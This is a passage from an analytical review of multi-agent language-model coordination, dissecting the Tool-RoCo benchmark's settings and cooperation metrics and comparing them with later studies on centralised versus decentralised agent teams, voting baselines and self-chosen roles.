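Language models also choose a plausible action at each step rather than trying to compute the best policy, and a full bin counts as a success even if they took a few unnecessary turns. The theory considers a planner that knows all the probabilities and gives each agent its rule in advance. A group of language models usually has no such planner. A model may therefore do well on a problem from a hard class or badly on one from an easy class.

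The difficulty of planning also doesn't determine how much a team can achieve. Pynadath and Tambe point out that removing all of a team's sensors makes the best plan easier to find but would likely lower the reward. For a staged test, the highest achievable score usually matters more than the complexity class. Still, the complexity results imply that no efficient general method converts a team's problem into a single agent's, so success as an orchestrator doesn't guarantee success among peers.

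Treating communication between language models as free is only an approximation. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a message of m tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) uses about 2m tokens, because one model must write it and another must read it. The receiver's context window also limits how many messages it can take in.

A message that is easy to send may still leave out what matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If two types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match whichever type it sees, so exchanging estimates tells them nothing new, while exchanging the types settles the question. In the experiment, which involved several product features, combining the agents' estimates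 gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and forwarding the underlying facts to a language model gave it in all 60. The two Qwen models tested had reported their probabilities exactly, so for them the accuracy was lost by sending estimates instead of facts.

Chu and Shen also found that models sometimes failed to send the right information or to use what they received. In a task where one agent had to look up an entry for another, the model Gemma failed to pass on the query in 32 of 50 exchanges. The larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries and still answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, though it answered all 25 when it had more room to reason. These were small models, and stronger ones may make fewer such mistakes, but even a stronger model can't recover information that was missing from the message it received.

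The advantage of a central view also depends on how well a model uses it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express that advantage with a standard result from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C the full context and M a set of messages derived from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a context can't add information about the answer, so one model that uses the whole context perfectly can do at least as well as a team that works from summaries. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks of agents that receive no new information from outside.

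In practice, models often become less accurate as their context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this loss with the information lost when one agent summarises its work for the next. They measured both losses while a model reconciled a ledger, and predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. The chain outperformed the single agent at all three lengths they tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 transactions. This was one task with one model, but it shows that the centralised setting need not have the highest score. In Tool-RoCo, Zhang and colleagues treat that setting as mainly representing the upper limit of efficiency, although its single prompt has to hold every robot's state and tools.

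### Four things that can change between settings

Between settings, a designer can change what each agent sees, how many agents make decisions, whether the agents can talk to each other, and who controls team membership. The puzzle shows how the first three affect the best possible score.

| Decision-makers | What each one sees | Messages between them | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Both bits | Not needed | 100% |
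| One | One bit | None available | 75% |
| Two | Both bits | None | 100% |
| Two | Its own bit | None | 75% |
| Two | Its own bit | One bit each way | 100% |

When a test goes straight from one decision-maker that sees both bits to two that see one bit each and can't exchange messages, the best possible score falls by 25 points. The drop comes from the missing information. Adding a second decision-maker doesn't lower the best score if both see both bits, and a single decision-maker that sees only one bit loses the same 25 points. A tester who makes both changes at once may mistake the drop for poor cooperation.

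The two agents lose the 25 points only when the designer both narrows their view and stops them from exchanging messages. Neither change lowers the score on its own, so the tester cannot divide the loss between them.

When one robot controls whether another takes part, a low score has another possible cause. Suppose Bob starts idle and waits, but Alice can activate Bob and then exchange bits. Alice needs Bob only when her bit is 1, because both should wait when it is 0. A perfect pair therefore scores 100% while activating Bob in half of the runs. If Alice never activates Bob, the pair scores 75%, the same as a perfect pair without messages, so we can't tell from the score alone whether Alice failed to activate Bob or the two had no way to communicate.

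Activation can also carry information. If Alice activates Bob only when her bit is 1, Bob can infer the bit without a message. In the puzzle this is no better than a one-way message, so the best score without other communication is still 75%. It might help in other tasks, and a designer who lets agents control membership may also be giving them a way to communicate.

Tool-RoCo changes several of these things at once when it replaces its central model with one model per robot. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead describes a framework built around one variable, the size of the decision space delegated to the agents. When several things change at once, even a large fall in the score may reveal little about the agents. For example, a pair that scores 70% on the puzzle with separate views and no messages is 30 points below the central decision-maker, but only 5 points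 below the best possible score for any pair under those conditions.

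## The Tool-RoCo benchmark: four settings, two measures and the results

Tool-RoCo is the most direct attempt so far to build a staged test for language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues run three robot tasks under four settings and count how often the agents recruit and release one another. The results are from November 2025 and are for an earlier generation of models. The design is still worth examining closely, because the meaning of the scores depends on details such as which robot can reach which cup.

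### Three jobs for robot arms

The tasks come from an earlier benchmark. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, gave each robot arm in a simulation its own language model and had the models discuss a plan before every move. Tool-RoCo adapts three of their six tasks:

- **Cabinet:** three robots have to put a cup and a mug on the right coasters. The cup is in a cabinet with two doors, and a robot has to hold each door open. Only Alice can reach the left door. Bob can reach the right door, and Chad can reach both the right door and the inside of the cabinet.
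- **Pack:** this is the grocery job for Alice and Bob. The items are close together, so the arms can collide.
- **Sort:** three robots have to move three cubes to their targets along a row of seven panels. Alice can reach panels 1 to 3, Bob 3 to 5 and Chad 5 to 7. The targets are panels 2, 4 and 6, and only one robot can reach each of them.

In Sort, several agents may have to move the same cube in turn. If Alice's cube starts on panel 7, Chad has to move it to panel 5, Bob from there to panel 3, and Alice from there to panel 2.

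Cabinet and Sort therefore need all three robots. Pack is different. In RoCo, either robot can pick up and place anything on the table, so one robot could fill the bin alone if it had enough time. Tool-RoCo's limit of ten turns may be too short for that, since Mandi and colleagues report that two-robot teams took about 10 or 11 steps in their successful Pack runs. Alice would probably activate Bob only to save time.

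The tasks also differ in the information each robot has. In RoCo, the robots in Pack and Sort have the location of every object, although in Sort each robot has only its own goal. In Cabinet, each robot has information about which objects it can reach, but not about which objects the others can reach. Removing the central model therefore removes more information in some tasks than in others.

### Other agents as tools

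Each agent in Tool-RoCo chooses from eight or nine tools. Most are common tools, such as PICK, OPEN and PLACE, which act on objects. The rest are cooperative tools, one to activate another agent and one to disconnect an agent that is no longer needed. Zhang and colleagues put both kinds in the same list, so a model can ask for help the same way it picks up a cup. The software records which agents are active, and the models can use this record when choosing their next call.

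The tester can count calls to the activation tool as well as check the final result. These calls are unambiguous and a program can log them, whereas someone has to interpret the text of a conversation.

The method covers only one part of cooperation, though. Neither cooperative tool lets one robot tell another, for example, that a door is stuck, and the paper describes no other way for the robots' models to exchange messages.

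### One turn in each setting

The four settings differ in whether one model controls all the robots or each robot has its own model, and in whether agents can use other agents as tools.

| | One model for all robots | One model for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Other agents are not tools** | Centralised cooperation | Decentralised cooperation |
| **Other agents are tools** | Centralised self-organisation | Self-organised cooperation |

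The opening turn of a Cabinet run, with both doors shut, shows how they differ.

In **centralised cooperation**, the single model might have Alice open the left door, Bob open the right door and Chad wait. All three robots are active in every turn, so the model never has to select which robots take part.

In **centralised self-organisation**, the same model sees the same scene but also decides which robots are active. It might activate Alice and Bob to open the doors and leave Chad idle until he can reach the cup. Once Chad has taken the cup out, the model could disconnect the other two. The robots have no models of their own here, so "recruiting" Alice means choosing which arm to use.

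In **decentralised cooperation**, all three robots are active, and no model can change that. Alice's model can infer that Alice should open the left door. The choice is harder for Chad's model, because Chad can also reach the right door. If Chad opens that door while Bob waits for Chad to do so, the doors are open but nobody is free to fetch the cup.

**Self-organised cooperation.** If the random draw activates Chad first, Chad's model can open the right door but will then find that it can't open the left one. It has to infer that the job needs another robot and activate Alice. Alice's model can then activate Bob, because every active agent has the cooperative tools. If the draw activates Alice first, Alice can open a door straight away but can't reach anything behind it.

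Zhang and colleagues present this order as a progression from simplest to hardest as well as one of rising autonomy.

The steps between neighbouring settings are uneven. Going from centralised cooperation to centralised self-organisation mainly shifts control of membership from the designer to the model. The next step, to decentralised cooperation, returns that control to the designer and also splits the decisions and the view of the scene among several models. The last step gives the agents control of membership, but only one of them is active at the start.

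### The rules and the basic measures

Zhang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each model ran every task five times in every setting, for a total of 240 episodes. An episode lasted up to ten turns, with up to five chances to replan after a call failed. The experiment cost about $110, or less than 50 cents per episode.

In settings where each robot had its own model, all the robots used the same one, so a weak partner could not lower a strong model's score. GPT-5 therefore worked only with copies of itself there, and a team of different models might behave differently.

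Before looking at cooperation, the benchmark measures how well a model handles tools at all:

- **Tool calling** is the share of calls that name a real tool. PICK counts, but the misspelling PCIK doesn't.
- **Parameter validation** is the share of calls whose parameters have the right format.
- **Execution validity** is the share of calls that work without breaking a physical constraint or clashing with another agent.
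- **Reflection rate** is the number of times the reward changed from one step to the next, divided by the number of tool calls.
- **Modification rate** is the same, but counts only increases in reward.
- **Win** is a yes-or-no mark for completing the task within the turn limit.

The reflection rate tracks changes in reward, so a model that seldom fails has few changes to record. In Sort under centralised self-organisation, 98% of GPT-5's calls executed and its reflection rate was 21%, compared with 63% and 70% for GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 is better at reflection, but GPT-5 may have had fewer failures to correct.

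### Two measures of cooperation

The cooperative tool ratio (CT) is the share of all tool calls that activate or deactivate another agent:

CT = cooperative tool calls ÷ all tool calls

The self-organisation ratio (SO) is the share of those cooperative calls that activate an agent:

SO = activation calls ÷ (cooperative tool calls + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A team that makes no cooperative calls therefore gets an SO of 0%.

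Suppose a team makes 20 tool calls. Two of them activate a robot and none deactivates one, so the team's CT is 10% (2/20) and its SO is 100% (2/2). Another team makes 20 calls, of which five activate a robot and five deactivate one. Its CT is 50% (10/20) and its SO is 50% (5/10).

Zhang and colleagues interpret a higher CT as a sign that a model makes better use of its teammates. The second team's CT is five times the first's, but the team may only have switched the same robot on and off. It also had only 10 calls left for the actual job, while the first team had 18.

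CT also depends on how many calls the job takes. A Cabinet team that starts with one active robot has to activate two more, once each. Its CT is 20% if it finishes in 10 calls, but only 4% if it needs 50 because the cup is awkward to grasp, even though it recruited the same robots.

SO has no obvious best value either. An agent can only release an active robot, so a team that activates two robots and later releases both has an SO of 50%. Much lower values would normally require pointless calls. An SO of 100% can be ideal when the job needs every robot until the end, so it doesn't by itself show a failure to release helpers. Releasing a robot that finishes early would save tokens, since its model would stop reading and replying, but it wouldn't make the team more likely to succeed.

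### Which teams won

The win marks fall off sharply once each robot has its own model.

| Model | Centralised cooperation | Centralised self-organisation | Decentralised cooperation | Self-organised cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Cabinet, Sort | None | None | None |
| GPT-5-mini | Pack, Sort | Cabinet | None | None |
| GPT-4.1 | All three | All three | None | None |
| GPT-5 | All three | All three | None | Cabinet, Pack |

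The four models together succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task in the first setting, 7 in the second, none in the third and 2 in the fourth. GPT-5 did better in the fourth setting, supposedly the highest, than in the third, which raises doubt about whether the settings form an ordered scale.

Each mark summarises five episodes, but the paper doesn't explain how. One success may have been enough to earn a mark. GPT-4o-mini has a mark in Cabinet under centralised cooperation, although fewer than one in ten of its calls executed, so it probably didn't succeed regularly. If one success was enough, a single missing mark is weak evidence of inability, because a team that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. The empty decentralised column is much stronger evidence, since it would then represent 60 episodes without a success.

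Poor formatting explains some of the failures. Under self-organised cooperation, GPT-4o-mini named a real tool in only about 2% of its calls, so the benchmark could barely test whether it would recruit other agents sensibly.

GPT-5's failures need another explanation, because it nearly always named a real tool but often used it in a way that the situation didn't allow. In decentralised Cabinet, 99% of its calls named a real tool, but only 49% had valid parameters and 21% executed. In decentralised Sort, 94% of its calls named a real tool and 70% executed, yet it didn't win.

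The lack of messages may be a large part of the reason. Mandi and colleagues ran each of the original tasks 20 times with GPT-4, an older model. They compared robots that each had a model and talked before acting with a central planner that saw everything. The talking robots succeeded in 75% of Cabinet runs against the planner's 90%, 44% of Pack runs against 82%, and 93% of Sort runs against 70%. In Sort, the robots found ways to help one another, while the central planner made mistakes trying to satisfy every robot's constraints at once.

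GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore manage these tasks with one model per robot, at least under RoCo's generous rules. After each discussion, the last speaker wrote a plan for the whole team, and before any robot moved, a program checked the plan and returned reasons for any failure. The comparison with Tool-RoCo is loose because the turn limits and tools also differ, but it suggests that the empty column reflects both what the robots could tell one another and how well they could cooperate.

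The Pack results may help explain why GPT-5 recovered under self-organised cooperation. In the decentralised setting, 53% of its calls had valid parameters and 37% executed, so 16% of all calls had the right format but still failed. Under self-organised cooperation, the figures were 85% and 84%, a gap of 1 point. For GPT-4.1, the gap fell from 31 points to 2. The gap may have narrowed because two arms that both start work at a crowded table can easily get in each other's way, while a robot that starts alone has no partner to collide with. This wouldn't explain why GPT-5 also formatted its parameters better.

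### How often the models recruited and released

CT and SO apply only to the two settings in which agents can activate one another. Each cell in the table below gives CT and then SO, in per cent. Where a model made no cooperative calls, the paper reports SO as 0, but the table shows a dash.

| Setting and task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised self-organisation** | | | | |
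| Cabinet | 1.73 / 90.91 | 2.38 / 92.59 | 8.19 / 73.91 | 9.28 / 72.73 |
| Pack | 0 / – | 1.78 / 100 | 5.69 / 84.32 | 2.08 / 50.00 |
| Sort | 0.45 / 100 | 1.69 / 100 | 4.47 / 100 | 2.06 / 84.61 |
| **Self-organised cooperation** | | | | |
| Cabinet | 0 / – | 4.17 / 100 | 17.16 / 100 | 26.31 / 100 |
| Pack | 0 / – | 0 / – | 1.19 / 100 | 5.73 / 100 |
| Sort | 1.78 / 100 | 1.72 / 100 | 2.78 / 100 | 10.81 / 100 |

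In the last setting, GPT-5 made cooperative calls more often than the other models did, and more often than it did under centralised self-organisation. Its recruitment also roughly matched what the tasks required. It recruited most in Cabinet, which needs three robots, and least in Pack, which needs two at most.

However, a higher CT doesn't necessarily mean success. GPT-5 succeeded in Pack with a CT of 5.73% but failed Sort with 10.81%, and GPT-4.1 failed Cabinet with 17.16%.

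The highest value in the table, GPT-5's 26.3% in self-organised Cabinet, probably overstates how much useful recruiting took place. One robot is active at the start and two are not, so if the team never releases anyone, five episodes allow at most ten useful activations. Ten activations would be 26.3% of 38 calls, or fewer than eight calls per episode. Yet a win takes at least eight: two activations, two doors to open, and a pick and a place for both the cup and the mug. Since only 30% of GPT-5's calls executed, it must have made far more than 38. GPT-5 therefore seems to have activated robots that were already working. Some of these repeats may have had a purpose, because each agent keeps its own list of active partners.

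Some low values do look like real failures. In Sort under centralised self-organisation, GPT-4o-mini activated a robot in fewer than one call in 200, although the task needs all three robots. It failed the task, which it had completed when all the robots were active by default. The share of its calls that named a real tool was 21% with all the robots active by default and 54% under self-organisation, so worse formatting of tool names can't be the cause.

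The SO values show that no model released a robot under self-organised cooperation. All the recorded deactivations happened under centralised self-organisation, where only GPT-5 deactivated robots in all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to keep agents active after they have stopped being useful, which wastes tokens. That may be true, but these tasks give a model little reason to release a robot, and the paper doesn't report how long any robot stayed active with nothing to do.

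Some of these percentages may also be based on very small counts. One activation and one deactivation in 96 calls would produce GPT-5's CT of 2.08% and SO of 50% in Pack. In that case, one more activation would have raised SO to 67%.

### The headline averages

Zhang and colleagues report that cooperative tools made up 7.09% of all tool calls, and that activations made up 96.42% of cooperative calls.

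Neither figure is the plain mean of the values in the table. The 24 CT values average 4.6%. The 24 SO values average 77.0%, including the zeros the paper reports for four cells without cooperative calls. Excluding those cells raises the SO average to 92.5%, still below the published figure.

Zhang and colleagues may have pooled the calls from all the runs before dividing, which would give more weight to runs with many calls. This could produce both figures if a large share of the calls came from runs with a high CT and an SO of 100%, such as those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in self-organised Cabinet. The paper doesn't report the number of calls or how it averaged the results, so this is only a possible explanation.

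Whichever average is right, it doesn't support the conclusion that agents "rarely invoked others as assistants". A CT of 7.09% is about one cooperative call in 14. A Cabinet team that activated both missing robots at the right moment and finished in 28 calls would have almost the same score. To show that agents activate others too rarely, a tester would have to compare the number of activations with the number the task required.

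### Stated limits and newer tests

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CT and SO can't capture everything about cooperation, so they also report the basic tool measures. They call their two cooperative tools naive and note that these can't represent every way of organising a group. They suggest adding more tools and measuring how quickly agents cooperate and how many activations are redundant. They also want to turn the benchmark into an environment for training models.

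Zhang and colleagues last revised the paper on 29 November 2025, three days after releasing it. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence comes from two benchmarks that put teams of agents in simulated homes.

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 897 household tasks, each testing one kind of coordination: dividing work, following an order, sharing a single tool or passing objects on. When one model controlled the whole team, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 84.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 78.5%.

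Chen and colleagues also compared central control with separate agents on a balanced set of 240 tasks. Averaged over four models, central control succeeded in 48.0% of the tasks, separate agents that could broadcast messages in 39.6%, and separate agents without messages in 36.7%. Central control did better, as it did in Tool-RoCo, but the largest drop was 11 points, far smaller than GPT-5's drop from three wins to none in Tool-RoCo.

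The action format may explain part of the difference. CoCoBench gives each agent a menu of actions that fit its task and the current state, and format errors ended only about 1% of episodes for the commercial models. Tool-RoCo describes no such menu for GPT-5 in the decentralised Cabinet runs, where half of the model's calls had invalid parameters.

CoCoBench also scores coordination against a reference solution. For tasks about dividing work, the score is

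min(1, M* ÷ M)

where M is the time the team took and M* is the time a reference plan takes. A team that needs 20 steps for a job that the reference plan finishes in 10 scores 0.5. Tool-RoCo has no such reference for recruitment, which is why a CT of 7% could be too low, too high or exactly right.

The other benchmark, *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows when releasing a teammate would be worthwhile. It varied team size from one agent to five while keeping the total number of steps at 60, so each member of a five-agent team had only 12. Adding agents improved results at first, then stopped helping, and then made them worse. A model that noticed it had one partner too many could therefore do better by releasing one. In Cabinet, by contrast, a team that releases a robot too early loses.

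Liu and colleagues also found that the best arrangement depended on the model and the size of the team. In pairs, most models did best when one agent collected reports and assigned the actions, but GPT-5.4 did about as well when both agents broadcast messages. As teams grew, the benefit of a leader levelled off, and broadcasting became more competitive.

In both newer benchmarks, the experimenters fix the team size before the task begins. The benchmarks show how 2026 models perform with and without a central decision-maker, but not whether those models would recruit the right partners or dismiss them.

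## Experiments that change who decides and keep the task fixed

If the settings of a staged test form a real scale, results should move in one direction as the designer hands control from an orchestrator to the agents. They didn't in Tool-RoCo, where GPT-5 did better in the last setting than in the one before it. Nor did results rise or fall steadily in larger experiments on office work, research questions, planning and factory scheduling. The best arrangement depends on the task and the model, and often on something else that the experimenters changed along with control.

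### One agent, a team with a leader, a team without one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026, compared five coordination structures:

- **Single agent:** one model does the whole task.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system strings their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among the agents, then collects and checks their work over several rounds.
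- **Decentralised:** every agent can message every other in rounds of debate, and the group settles on an answer by consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a limited number of messages.

Kim and colleagues ran these structures on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, which gave 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. They also matched the computing budget, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

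The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
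| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

Kim and colleagues report the results as percentage changes relative to the single agent, which makes them look larger than they would in percentage points. The centralised team's gain of 80.8% on financial analysis is a rise of 28 percentage points, and the decentralised team's gain of 9.2% on web search is a rise of 3 points. On planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, with losses from 39% for the hybrid team to 70% for the independent agents.

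Records of individual runs may explain why finance and planning differ so much. A question about a company can be split into parts. One agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can examine the effects on its operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent has to work through these sources one at a time and covers fewer of them.

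To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and then craft, and each step depends on the one before. The centralised team still divided the job. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third did work that the task needed. Since the budget was fixed, the team had less left for planning.

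The centralised and decentralised columns are the important comparison for a staged test, because moving from one to the other takes the decisions away from an orchestrator and gives them to the agents. The two differ by at most 5 points on any of these benchmarks, and the decentralised team is ahead on three of the five. Replacing one agent with a team had much larger effects, from a gain of 28 points on financial analysis to a loss of about 40 on planning. In these experiments, whether the work was divided mattered much more than whether a leader or a group of peers made the decisions.

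An orchestrator's results also depend heavily on the agents it directs. In a further experiment on web search, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within each company's range. In centralised teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one for every company's models. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator succeeded in 42% of tasks, and a team of only strong models succeeded in 32%. A centralised team's score, if used to measure how well a model orchestrates, may therefore reflect how well that model performs as a worker instead.

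None of the five structures lets the agents choose their partners. The experimenters set the size of each team, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large groups would organise themselves. Their comparison therefore does not reach the highest setting of a test like Tool-RoCo.

### The error figures and the prediction formula

Kim and colleagues also report that errors are amplified 17.2 times by independent agents, 7.8 times by decentralised teams and 4.4 times by centralised teams. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed about half of the tasks.

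The figures come from an analysis of the text that the agents produced while working, and estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues define a second measure for the tasks themselves:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

This comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ranking is plausible because an orchestrator that checks its workers' answers can catch mistakes that independent agents pass on to the final result. But the difference in completed tasks is far smaller than one would expect from the figures of 17.2 and 4.4.

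The paper also presents a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the same task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. Kim and colleagues tested the formula on configurations they had not used to fit it. Its R² was 0.373, meaning it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates.

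That is a modest fit, and the coordination measures contribute little to it. A version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. One reason may be that each measure has the same value for a given structure on all six benchmarks, so it adds little information beyond which structure was used.

The formula is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on unfamiliar kinds of tasks remain hard to predict.

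They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45% of tasks. Planning and software repair fit the rule, but on office tasks the decentralised team beat a single agent that was already at 62.9%. The term that expresses the rule in their formula also loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

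### What a single agent can do with the same money

A team usually produces more text than one agent, and more text tends to improve answers whoever writes it, so a fair comparison has to allow for the difference. Kim and colleagues matched the reasoning budget, but their own figures show that the single agent and the centralised team had nearly the same average success rate, while the single agent achieved about three times as much success per token. The matching therefore seems not to have covered everything the teams wrote.

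In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) spent extra money on the single agent in a simple way. The model answered each question five times, reasoning step by step each time, and they used the most common answer. They compared this with six systems that automatically design a team of agents, mostly under some form of central control.

Voting over five answers usually matched or beat the automatic teams, often for much less money. With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, voting got 83.9% of questions right for $67. The best automatic team got 81.6% for $126, and the most expensive got 71.6% for $1,370. Difficult mathematics was an exception, with voting at 33.9% for $116, one automatic team at 37.6% for $147, and another at 38.2% for $1,288.

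Many of the teams worked, in effect, as single agents. DyLAN gives its agents expert roles, such as physicist or chemist, and lets them discuss the answer, but with GPT-5 the agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. On science questions, replacing the experts with four identical "assistants" raised the score from 53.4% to 54.4%. AFlow searches for the best way to organise a team, and half of its 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. A tester who looked only at diagrams of these systems would greatly overestimate how much their agents coordinated.

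Tran and Kiela found a similar result when they gave a single agent and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, except when the experimenters degraded its use of the context past a certain point.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suspected that ordinary benchmarks might be unfair to teams, so they built a task to suit teams. In Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR), the model receives tables of share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. It must work out the dates on which each investor could have reached a target profit, and who could have done so first or last. The work for each investor is separate until the final comparison.

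GPT-5 solved 57.0% of these problems when it generated five answers and took a vote. The automatic teams did at most slightly better, but a team the researchers designed by hand solved 96.5% at a similar cost to voting. In that team, one agent reads the structure of the problem, some look up prices and trades, and others do the calculations. An ordinary program decides who does what and makes the final comparison.

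The best result in the study therefore came from agents with almost no say in how they worked together. The program did part of the job that the single agent had to do for itself, so the result isn't pure evidence for central control by a model. The design also didn't help every model. With GPT-4o, it scored 22.6%, against 22.1% for voting, because the model made too many lookup and calculation mistakes.

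The voting result also shows that working separately doesn't fully explain why Kim and colleagues' independent agents came last on most benchmarks. Five separate attempts and a vote also involve no communication, but the vote discards minority answers, while Kim and colleagues' system kept everything.

### Letting the agents choose their roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, went further up the scale by letting agents decide what to do and whether to take part. The tasks were written plans and analyses, such as a plan to move a company to a stricter security system. Dochkina compared four main protocols, or sets of rules for working together:

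- **Coordinator:** the first agent reads the task and assigns a role to each of the others, which then work at the same time.
- **Sequential:** the agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of all the agents before it, then chooses a role and contributes, or decides to stay out.
- **Broadcast:** all the agents announce at once which role they intend to take. In a second round, each reads the announcements and makes its final decision.
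- **Shared:** each agent can look up the roles that agents took in earlier tasks. All of them then decide at once, without seeing what the others are doing in the current one.

In the Sequential version of the security plan, the first agent might list the company's systems. The second would read that list and decide to rank the risks, and the fifth might find that it had nothing left to add. In the Shared version, three agents might all start listing the systems.

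A separate language model judged the results. It gave each one 1 to 4 points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.25. In a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the scores were:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it works | Quality |
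|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | The coordinator's instructions | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent | Finished work by earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

If these protocols are in order of autonomy, quality rises and then falls as autonomy increases. Dochkina calls this the "endogeneity paradox" and concludes that agents do best when they have a little imposed structure and choose their own roles.

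The paper's headline 44% advantage is the gap between Sequential and Shared in this pilot, where the judge gave Sequential an average of about 2.9 out of 4 and Shared about 2.0. Dochkina reports no scores for Broadcast or Shared with the stronger models, so it's unclear whether those models would also do badly under them.

The comparison between Sequential and Coordinator has better support. Dochkina repeated it with 16 agents and 120 tasks for each of three stronger models. On tasks with several dependent phases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 under Sequential and 0.767 under Coordinator, a 14% advantage for Sequential. The advantage was about 12% for both open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

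This advantage may come from seeing earlier agents' work rather than from choosing one's own role. Agents in the Sequential protocol can read and build on what earlier agents wrote, while the Coordinator's agents all work at the same time. Dochkina herself attributes the advantage to this difference, arguing that finished work is a better guide than intentions, old records or one agent's plan. A cleaner test of autonomy would have had a coordinator assign roles to agents that then worked in sequence.

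In another experiment, eight agents either chose their roles freely or worked in fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free choice (0.594) than with fixed roles (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower with free choice (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that a model must be good enough before it benefits from organising itself. But GLM-5 scored 12% higher under Sequential than under Coordinator, so the reversal applies to free choice of roles in general, not to the Sequential protocol. Results from two models are also weak evidence for a capability threshold.

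The Sequential protocol listed staying out of a task as an option for each agent. Claude agents chose it 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. In Tool-RoCo's self-organised setting, no agent ever released another. Unlike releasing another agent, staying out did not require an agent to judge how useful the others were.

Dochkina generated all the tasks artificially and used no human judges. Dochkina notes that language-model judges may prefer longer answers. This preference could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to what the others have written. The experiment is reasonable evidence that agents can work without assigned roles, but weaker evidence about how much better they perform without them.

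### An index from central to decentralised control

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Peng, Lin and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to vary control by degrees, using an index *d*. At *d* = 0, a central system receives the whole request, plans the work, picks an agent for each step and reviews the results. At *d* = 1, the request goes to a decentralised system, where the agent holding it can do the work, split it or pass it on. All the agents run on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

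Between these ends, a coordinator first splits the request into pieces and then sends each piece to one system or the other at random. The index has two ranges:

- For *d* above 0 and up to 0.5, the pieces are very small, and the chance that a piece goes to the decentralised system is 2*d*.
- For *d* above 0.5 and below 1, the pieces are larger, and the chance is 2*d* − 1.

At *d* = 0.25, each system gets half of the small pieces, and at *d* = 0.75, each gets half of the larger ones. As *d* increases, the share of decentralised work reaches 100% at 0.5, drops to almost nothing at 0.5001, and then climbs again.

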